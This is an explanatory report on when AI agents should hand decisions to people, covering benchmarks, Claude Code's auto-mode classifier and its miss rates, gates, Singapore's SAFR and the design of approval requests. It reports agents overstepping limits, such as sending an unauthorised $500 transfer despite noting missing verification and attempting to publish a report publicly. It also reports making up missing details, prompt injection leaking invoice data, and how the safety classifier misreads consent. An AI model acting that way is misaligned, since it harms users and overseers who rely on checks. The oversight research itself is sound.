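Before it finishes, the small model can also continue a little longer to see whether the situation becomes clearer. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% for a rule that ignored it, and got more answers right.

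He also ran one test with real models, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. Handing 37% of the tasks to the large model raised the share solved to 74.7%, while the two models together wrote about as much text as the small one would have alone. The test covered only one pair of models in one run, and it used a simpler rule than the one he shows to be optimal.

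The main danger for such a system is a model that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often even though it needed help just as much. No threshold can correct for this, because these failures look the same as successes.

The programming test is also a reason to doubt the 5% error rate assumed for the shop's manager. The large model failed on 19% of all tasks, but on 44% of those that the small model had failed. Cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the helper too, so a shop that measures its manager's error rate on ordinary refunds will probably underestimate it for the requests the agent sends him.

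### Whether agents ask when information is missing

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 remove information from a task and record whether the agent asks for it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested on an early one, *Noisy-ToolBench*, made up missing details instead of asking for them.

More recent models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two models asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which time an agent may already have acted on a guess.

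The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls, in 20,160 runs. When instructions were vague or incomplete, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of harness changed the rate more than the choice of model did.

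A low rate is not always a fault. The tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* come from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with information removed, and an agent can get past some of the gaps without help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses only gaps that an agent cannot guess its way past. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has several, and the agent has to resolve all of them to succeed. Four leading models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks with full information, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

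Trinh and colleagues also measured the share of gaps that an agent asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. They combined the two into one score so that an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores only 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the programming tasks, the figures fell to 35% and 26%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks.

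Many gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, "my order" seems clear to the shop's agent until it looks up the customer and finds two orders. The agent should do that lookup before asking a question, without cancelling anything in the process.

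Agents do not always follow that order. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

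Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back, so more capable models will not necessarily ask better questions. Either a question or an explicit refusal counts as holding back on the benchmark, so a model could score well by refusing tasks without asking anyone at the shop for a decision.

Most of these tests also use a program in place of the person who answers, which can make asking look more effective than it is. Tang and colleagues compared 19 people with an ordinary simulated user. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, the people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated user. For example, a real customer who is asked which order she means may answer "the one I ordered last week" when she placed two orders that week.

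Instructions alone may not produce better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Training looks more promising. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for finding gaps with relevant questions, its questions and success rate improved, including on a kind of task it had not trained on.

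### What Claude Code stops to ask

Data from real use are scarcer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were:

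| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Roughly a quarter of the stops concerned access or approval. Most of the others were about what the user wanted or what the agent needed to know.

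The higher rate on complex tasks is consistent with an agent that asks when it is unsure. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also sorted the stops into these categories itself. Above all, the data do not show what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead, so they cannot show whether the questions were worth asking.

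Answering also takes unusually little time and effort here, because a programmer in an interactive session is often at the keyboard and can choose between two approaches in seconds. The same rate of questions could be far too high for the shop's manager, who has to leave other work and read about a customer he has never met.

### Why confidence cannot settle a question of authority

Now suppose the customer replies that she means the €640 order. It has not shipped, and the shop's terms provide for a full refund. The agent is 99% sure that the money is due. With the earlier figures, the expected cost of paying is €0.40 and the cost of asking is €6, so under the cost rule the agent should pay. It still isn't allowed to, because the manager has reserved decisions on refunds above €200 for himself.

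The rule goes wrong because p measures how likely a decision is to be right, while the limit determines who may make it. In the model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the right answer is whatever the person would prefer, so a p of 99% means the manager would almost certainly agree. But predicting that he would agree is not the same as getting his agreement. He may want to offer an exchange first, he may know that this customer has a disputed payment, or he may not make up his mind until somebody asks him.

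The limit also protects the shop when the agent is confident but wrong. An overconfident agent may be as sure of a wrong refund as of a right one, and a dishonest customer can make it more sure by inventing details. If the agent could ignore the limit whenever it was confident, the limit would fail in the cases where the shop most needs it.

One could try to build authority into the rule by adding a penalty for acting without permission. If the penalty were €3, a confident agent would still pay the €640, because asking costs €6. If the penalty were more than €6, the agent would never pay without asking, so the penalty would have the same effect as the shop's limit but be harder to read and easier to set wrongly.

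It is simpler to check authority first and then apply the cost rule only to actions the agent is allowed to take. The check on amounts needs no estimate. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns written policies into programs. Ordinary code in these programs computes counts and thresholds exactly, and a language model judges only what requires interpretation. Code that adds up all refunds on an order would also catch an agent that tried to split €640 into four payments of €160.

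When the agent lacks the authority to act, it has to choose between asking and refusing. It compares the cost of asking, c_l + e·c_w, with the cost of refusing, c_r, and p does not affect the choice. For the €640 refund, asking costs €6 and refusing costs €15, so the agent should send the request to the manager. If a customer wants a €3 voucher that the agent may not give, refusing might cost the shop only €1, which is less than the cost of the manager's time, so it is reasonable for the agent to refuse politely without asking the manager.

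Authority does not make up for missing knowledge either. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, as summarised by Liu and colleagues, propose a checkpoint before each tool call that handles these problems separately. The agent asks for clarification if its instructions have gaps, carries out a limited check if something still needs verifying, and hands over the decision if it lacks authority.

Models follow explicit limits well, as Pochampally's tests showed, but they do much worse when limits are not stated clearly. When Huang and colleagues left restrictions out of the instructions, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but none of the completed runs stayed within the missing restrictions. Agents can hardly be expected to follow rules they have not seen, but they also did poorly when the instructions mentioned the restrictions only vaguely, which gave them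 something to ask about. They completed 72.3% of those tasks and stayed within the restrictions in fewer than half of the completed ones, so an agent's ability to finish a task is not evidence that it has permission to do it.

A model may recognise a problem and still go ahead. In one task that Liu and colleagues describe, the tool for verifying a payment was missing. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both acknowledged this and then sent the unauthorised $500 transfer.

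## Whether the agent or an outside check should raise the question

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noticed that they could not verify the $500 payment, but sent it anyway. Software that released no transfer without a completed verification would have blocked the payment whether or not the models had noticed the problem. This kind of check, called a gate, sits outside the agent and allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer. Escalation can therefore be agent-raised, when the agent decides that it should ask, or gate-raised, when the agent tries to act and the gate sends the action to a reviewer.

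### Who decides in HEM and CHEQ

In HEM, a program called the controller decides whether to ask a person. It checks each change an agent proposes to a record, such as an order, and sends any escalation request itself. The agent cannot opt out, and the application around it cannot suppress the request. Sato also requires the controller to stop whenever the agent declares that it needs a person, even if policy would have permitted the change.

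Sato contrasts this with *CHEQ*, the expired draft for confirming agents' actions, and calls its confirmations "agent-elected". That description does not fit, because the server that carries out the action, not the agent, decides whether a person must confirm it, under a policy that the user or the service has set in advance. For example, an airline's customer might require confirmation of any flight over $100 that an agent books.

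1. The agent calls the airline's booking tool. The server recognises from the caller's credentials or network address that it is dealing with an agent.
2. Instead of booking, the server replies that the request needs confirmation. It returns three web addresses, one for the confirmation page, one for the details of the transaction and one where the agent can later collect the result.
3. The agent passes the addresses to the user's application, which opens the confirmation page. The user logs in and sees the flight, date and price as the airline holds them.
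4. If the user accepts, the confirmation service signs the details and returns them to the airline, which makes the booking.

In the draft's example, a user weighs business class against coach for a long time, then writes "go ahead and book it". The agent wrongly concludes that the user wants business class. An agent that is sure of its reading has no reason to ask, but the confirmation page would show the user the fare whether or not the agent had doubts. The agent carries the confirmation request to the user and can fail to pass it on, but then the flight stays unbooked.

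CHEQ sends its question to the user dealing with the agent, who in the shop is the customer. This would help with her first message, because if the agent guessed that "my order" meant the €90 one, she would see that order on the confirmation page and could correct the mistake. Her €640 refund would still need a gate that sends the question to the manager.

### What a gate cannot catch

A gate on the refund tool would let the wrong €90 refund through, because the order exists, the amount is within the limit, and nothing in the tool call shows that the customer has a second order. The agent can more easily notice the problem because it has her message and both orders. It may still miss it, as the benchmarks on missing information showed. The shop could instead require confirmation of every cancellation, but this would bother many customers whose meaning was clear.

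A gate that checks tool calls misses refusals, even when it works perfectly. Suppose the shop's instructions say "never refund more than €200". If a customer asks for more, a model that follows this rule refuses and never calls the refund tool, so the gate has nothing to check and the manager never learns of the request. This is the likely outcome, because current models follow explicit limits well.

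The shop can fix this by telling the agent to submit any refund that the terms appear to allow, and having the gate send those above €200 to the manager. The agent then has no reason to refuse, and the request reaches the manager through the ordinary refund tool. But the instruction no longer acts as a second safeguard, so if someone misconfigures the gate, the agent will submit a €640 refund and the shop will pay it.

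### Rule-based handoff in customer service

Customer-service software can also monitor the conversation instead of the tool calls. In rule-based handoff, a member of staff takes over from the automated system when a fixed condition is met. The condition might be a phrase such as "speak to a person", a mention of legal action, an amount above a limit, or two failed attempts to answer the same question. A shop could also catch refusals by handing over every conversation in which a customer asked for a refund and the agent declined.

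Rules of this kind match what is easy to detect. "Cancel my order and refund me" contains no alarming word, and a rule broad enough to catch it would catch most cancellations. Handoff also takes more work than a decision request, because the member of staff has to read the conversation and continue it, while the manager only has to decide about one refund.

Human oversight can be expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the model's processing 20% to 25%. This is a second-hand figure from a vendor's executive and covers one kind of workflow, so it can't be applied to other businesses. Pan also advises more generally that a bank should be able to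 name the risk each human checkpoint reduces, and should check whether reviewers there actually catch problems or change what the agent does.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is a gate that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans use it from 14 August unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A proposed action goes through up to three checks.

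1. **Allow rules.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has already allowed, except that auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project's own folder, because the programmer can inspect those changes through version control.
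3. **The classifier.** A separate model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own explanations.

The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons before it decides. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs and sending data to a service the user never named. Then it checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action.

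Anthropic's "deny-and-continue" approach returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, and involves a person only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. In runs that have no interface for asking a person, the software terminates the process instead.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for a few actions that cannot be approved within auto mode, mainly sending code or secrets to outside services. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

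### How often the gate is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Error | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager action missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leak missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 0.4% is about 40 of the 10,000 calls, enough to place the rate for this kind of work between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The rate may differ for other users, since all the calls came from Anthropic's employees.

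The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the gate probably misses a substantial share of overeager actions, but the size of that share is unclear. The cases also weren't a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage, so the gate may do worse on new cases.

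In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. An outside check built on a language model can therefore make the same mistake as the agent it checks about what the user has authorised.

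Later figures come from different tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use. In a separate study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Neither test measured what an overeager agent does in real work, so these results don't replace the 17%.

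Two other comparisons are weaker evidence for the gate than they appear. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the gate, so the models were already resisting almost all of them. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

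### What deny and continue hides

Returning a denial to the agent saves people a great deal of attention, because each false alarm would otherwise interrupt someone. If the classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way and loses one attempt.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With Anthropic's error rates, 10,000 actions would produce about 40 mistaken blocks and eight correct ones. If every denial went to a person for decision, five requests out of six would concern something harmless. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. A programmer at the keyboard could probably handle that many. A manager responsible for 300 conversations a day would get at least 30 requests at the same rate.

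The drawback of this saving is that the principal may never learn what the gate blocked. If an agent never had three actions blocked in a row, the software could block nineteen before involving a person, and the user would learn of them only if the agent mentioned them or the user read the log. One blocked action can matter more than all the rest. In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. If the agent had quietly used another private folder instead, the report would have been just as safe, but the user would not have known that it had almost become public.

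In the shop, deny and continue could lose the request altogether. If the gate on the refund tool blocks the €640 payment and returns "over the limit", the agent has no safer method to try, because only the manager's permission is missing. It apologises and closes the conversation after one denial, well short of three. The request still ends in refusal without reaching the manager, except that the gate now refuses it instead of the agent.

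It is better to check whether another method could achieve what the requester wants than to count denials. A count measures how persistent the agent is, and a single denial can need a person's decision. If the agent tried to delete a whole folder to remove one file, it can delete just the file without asking anyone. If only permission would help, and someone has the authority to give it, the gate should create a decision request at the first denial. The remaining blocks can go into a short list at the end of the session, with what the agent did instead, which the user can skim without having to answer anything.

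Terminating a run that has no interface is safe in that the agent does nothing further. But a programmer who left it working overnight finds in the morning that it has stopped, perhaps with most of the work undone. The shop's agent is in much the same position because the manager is not in the conversation. A decision queue gives such an agent somewhere to send its question. Anthropic's figures do not show whether agents that have a working way to raise a problem behave differently after a block than agents that don't.

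### Singapore's four outcomes

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with eight financial and payments companies on 3 July 2026. SAFR proposes checks between an agent's decision and its execution, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The agent first declares what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. One component confirms that the agent is registered, and another supplies the rules that apply, drawn from regulation, company policy and the user's mandate. A "disposition engine" then chooses one of four outcomes, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed records the decision.

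PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes the outcomes in plain terms. The shop could use them like this.

| Outcome | What happens | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A refund of €90 |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, flagged for review | A third refund to one customer in a month |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person's approval | A refund of €640 |
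| Deny | The action does not happen | Giving a stranger a customer's address |

Auto mode has no close equivalent of "observe", which lets a person learn of an action without delaying it. The flag comes too late to prevent the action, so "observe" suits actions that the shop can reverse or where it can tolerate a mistake. The log also covers denials, so a principal could find out what the gate blocked if someone reads it.

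SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS is developing it further and has released a reference implementation for firms to experiment with. Rajah & Tann list applications in payments, wealth management and client work, but give no error rates. Practical experience may still be limited, as an executive at a compliance-software company says in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* that many banks are still running their AI pilots in controlled environments.

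According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, Chia Der Jiun, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said at a conference in November 2026 that the strength of controls should depend on how much discretion an agent has and how much its actions can affect. By that standard, the shop's refund tool needs a check the agent cannot bypass, because a payment is hard to recover and the amount is easy to check.

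## What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the gate has sent the €640 refund to the manager for a decision. He has not read the conversation and will probably decide from whatever appears on his screen. A decision request is sufficient if he can decide from it without redoing the agent's work and can tell what the agent does not know. The agent has saved him little work if he has to open the order and read the chat. He may also assume that somebody has checked a fact if the request doesn't show that it is unchecked.

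### Two requests for the same refund

The shortest request the agent could send is this:

> Approve refund? Yes/No

The manager can answer the request in a second, but he can go wrong in several ways. It gives no amount, so he may take it for a small refund. He may assume that the goods have come back, or that this is the customer's only order. If he answers yes, he may not realise that the agent will also cancel the order. A no is even less clear, because the agent might then let the order ship, or cancel it and keep the money. The request also gives no deadline, so he may leave it until Monday, when the desk the customer no longer wants is already on its way.

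A careful manager would avoid these mistakes by looking up the order and reading the conversation, but the agent has already done both. A complete request could look like this (the details are invented).

| Part | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Question | Cancel order 1182 (a desk) and refund €640 to the customer's card? |
| Customer's words | "cancel my order and refund me". Asked which of her two open orders she meant, she wrote "the desk" |
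| Sender | Logged in to the account that placed the order |
| Why the agent stopped | Refunds above €200 need the manager's approval |
| Done so far | The agent looked up both orders. It has cancelled nothing and paid nothing |
| Evidence | Order record at 14:05 today: paid in full, not shipped. Shop's terms: full refund before dispatch |
| Not known | Whether she has disputed the card payment, which the agent cannot look up. Whether she would accept an exchange, which it has not asked |
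| Options | Refund: the shop pays €640 and cannot reverse the payment. Offer an exchange: the order waits for her reply. Decline: the order ships tonight. Ask the agent for more information |
| Needed by | 17:00 today, when the warehouse closes tonight's shipment |
| If nobody answers | The order misses tonight's shipment and stays open. The shop pays nothing |

The manager may know that this customer disputed the payment last week. He can see from the complete request that the agent has not taken the dispute into account, but he would have no reason to mention it if he were asked only "Approve refund?"

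### What each part is for

The question should name the exact action the software will carry out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, the item and the recipient as trusted software recorded them, because an agent's paraphrase may leave something out. An approve button suits only some questions. Fondsites' practitioner's guide, *AI Agent Escalation Paths*, warns that if every escalation offers only an approve button, people may authorise work without resolving the underlying problem. If two of the shop's refund rules conflict, for example, the agent should ask the manager which rule applies.

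Seeing the customer's own words lets the reviewer catch a misreading by the agent. A summary such as "Customer wants to cancel the desk" is an interpretation, and it would look the same if the agent had guessed. Hossain and colleagues also quote the principal's original restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to judge the action from memory of the instruction. It also helps to show how the sender was identified, because a customer who has logged in to the account has given better evidence of identity than somebody who gives the same name in an e-mail.

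The manager can tell from the agent's reason for stopping whether it needs his permission or his knowledge. If the agent needs both but mentions only that it lacks permission, he may grant permission without resolving its doubt.

The account of the agent's work has to distinguish what it planned, what it attempted and what it completed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes this distinction in its instructions to a model that searches an agent's log for the decision that most needs the user's confirmation. "Refund of €640 processed" could mean that the agent prepared the payment, that it tried to send the payment but the tool failed, or that the money was sent. A manager who thinks the refund failed when it went through could pay the customer twice.

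The reviewer should see the consequence of each option, including declining. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that people deciding on permissions care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "modify" button beside "approve" and "reject", because a reviewer may agree only in part. It also recommends stating clearly what happens if the reviewer does not respond.

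Finally, the request should list what the agent could not establish. The software that Hossain and colleagues built gives one of three verdicts on an action: allowed, violation or unknown. It reports missing evidence as missing instead of treating the action as safe. In the shop, "no dispute found" would mislead the manager if the agent had no access to the dispute records.

### What HEM and AWS put in a request

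HEM, Sato's draft protocol, specifies the fields of a decision request in detail. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists four items that should let a reviewer decide quickly. The table compares both with the parts above.

| Part | HEM's fields | AWS's list |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Requested action | Action description |
| Requester's words | None | None |
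| Sender | Identifiers for the agent's session and authorisation, none for the requester | None |
| Why the agent stopped | Trigger class, plus a reference to the policy's rationale if a policy caused the stop | Agent's reasoning, in part |
| Done so far | Details of the trigger | Execution history |
| Evidence | Summary of the record's state | Execution history, in part |
| Not known | A confidence figure | Agent's reasoning, in part |
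| Options and consequences | Actions that would become available after approval | Impact assessment |
| Deadline | Seconds allowed for each reviewer | None |
| If nobody answers | None, because the shop sets this in the configuration | None |

Sato intends the record summary to let a reviewer decide without access to the full record. For the refund, the summary would give the order's current state, such as "awaiting dispatch", and the actions the agent could take next. Another summary covers the agent's intent: its goal, the type of reasoning it used, its confidence and the action it requests. The policy rationale explains why the shop's rule sends such refunds to a person. The request contains only a reference to this rationale, so the manager's screen would have to fetch the text.

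The most important omission is the requester's own words. The manager would read the agent's description of its goal, after the software had removed personal details. If the agent had misunderstood "my order", the manager could not tell from the required fields. A shop could quote the requester in the optional field that HEM leaves for each implementation to define.

HEM also requires a summary of the agent's trust score and how that score has changed. This may help a reviewer who sees requests from many agents. But the score contains no information about this refund, and a high score could encourage the manager to skip the evidence.

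HEM handles options more thoroughly. If a request offers a choice, it must contain two to five options, each with a plain statement of what will happen and whether anyone can undo it. The software lists them in random or alphabetical order, may recommend at most one, and may not use loaded language. "This action will delete the booking record" is acceptable, but Sato rules out adding "unfortunately".

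In one worked example, a user asks an agent to research a subject, write a report and e-mail it to clients. The agent has 45,000 tokens (the small units of text that a language model processes) left in its budget and estimates that the whole job needs 95,000. Its request to the reviewer shows how much of the job the remaining tokens would cover.

| Stopping point | Tokens needed from now | Within budget |
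|---|---|---|
| Research complete | 40,000 | Yes |
| Report complete | 60,000 | No |
| E-mails sent | 95,000 | No |

It then offers three options: stopping after the research, buying a larger plan, or waiting seven hours until the budget resets. This is better than "Budget low. Continue?" because the user can see that the remaining tokens are enough for the research but not for the report.

The example still leaves out information the user needs, including the price of the larger plan. The estimates are given without a margin of error, and if the research took over 12.5% more than expected, the budget would run out before it was finished. The software recommends stopping after the research, although it also lists waiting as a workable option, which might get the whole job done at no extra charge. The software has no information about the user's plans, so it can't determine whether seven hours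 matters. It would be more useful to say that the choice depends on when the user needs the report.

### What reviewers catch with more information

Hossain and colleagues tested how the contents of an approval screen affect decisions about actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

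The same thing could happen in the shop. A request to refund €240 looks modest until the manager learns that the agent has already refunded €400 on the same order in two payments of €200.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
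| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact action and its combined effect in one place, with links to the events behind it. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It did not label this as a breach of the user's rule.

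Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rearranged screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the screen before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these two screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

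The study was small and exploratory, and its volunteers had no stake in the invented tasks. Half of the requests were unsafe, a much higher share than a shop's manager would see, so the volunteers may have been unusually alert. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best screen. The statements on that screen were also correct by design. In the researchers' tests, the software that would have to produce these statements detected 89.2% of violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes get no warning.

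### Evidence and the agent's argument

AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning in a review request. In auto mode, however, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because it was concerned that an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that "the user implicitly approved it earlier".

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, and the classifier did worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. But it added both kinds of text together, so the agent's messages may account for only part of the drop, and it does not publish the drop's size. In another test, when the classifier saw only the actions and not the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked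 things the user had plainly asked for, which is another reason to show a reviewer the requester's words.

Unlike a classifier, the manager knows things that are not in the request, and he can ask the agent a question. But explanations can mislead people too. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

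People who saw a neutral explanation followed the model more often than people who saw only its prediction, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which may be why accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, but they slowed people down.

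This is a warning for the shop, though its manager has less information than the participants had. They already had the facts of each case, so an explanation could add only an argument. He has not seen the conversation, so the agent's account may contain facts he lacks. But the participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, while he may never find out that a refund was a mistake. He therefore has less chance to notice that the agent's explanations are unreliable.

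In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people use when they have both evidence and an explanation. Their 208 participants each judged eight cases in which an AI system had labelled a claim true or false. They could open the two documents the system had relied on, and could accept its verdict or call for more research. Whether or not the system was right, participants overwhelmingly named the documents as most useful. They used the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable each source was. A decision request should therefore say where each piece of evidence comes from.

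*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a small correlation (0.26) between how much people felt they relied on an AI system and how often they used its explanations. People who already trust a system may be more willing to read its explanations, so the correlation does not show that explanations cause reliance. Some participants used the explanations critically and lost trust when the system's decision contradicted the evidence.

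So Anthropic's reason for hiding the explanation partly applies to people. Hossain and colleagues point to earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance unless they made the answer easier to check. The request should therefore open with a fact and its source, such as "The order has not shipped, according to the warehouse record at 14:05", rather than "I recommend approval because this is a loyal customer with a genuine problem", which gives the manager nothing to check. The agent's recommendation can go below the evidence, labelled as the agent's opinion, or behind a button that the manager presses after forming his own view.

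However, easier checking does not guarantee better decisions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic logs of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Length and private data

A complete request can be too long to use. Fondsites recommends a handoff that is shorter than the transcript and written to help someone continue the work, not to defend the agent. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* limits the evidence for the decision it singles out to one or two pieces, and allows the second only if the reviewer needs it to judge the impact or how well the agent checked its work.

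Moving detail behind links shortens the request, but many people will not open them. Warren and colleagues cite a study of AI answers with linked sources in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The request itself therefore has to show anything that could change the manager's answer, such as the payment dispute and the shipping deadline. The customer's earlier purchases and the full conversation can go behind links. The same test should decide which unknowns to show, since that list could otherwise keep growing. A participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggested highlighting the requirements that the agent had not verified and listing its assumptions in order of importance.

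Privacy is another reason to keep the request short. HEM allows delivery by e-mail, phone notification or messaging service, and each can leave a copy of the customer's data outside the shop's system. Sato therefore limits personal data to what the reviewer needs for an informed decision. When an agent reports signs of illegal activity, the evidence must describe the pattern without any personal data and refer to its source by an internal identifier.

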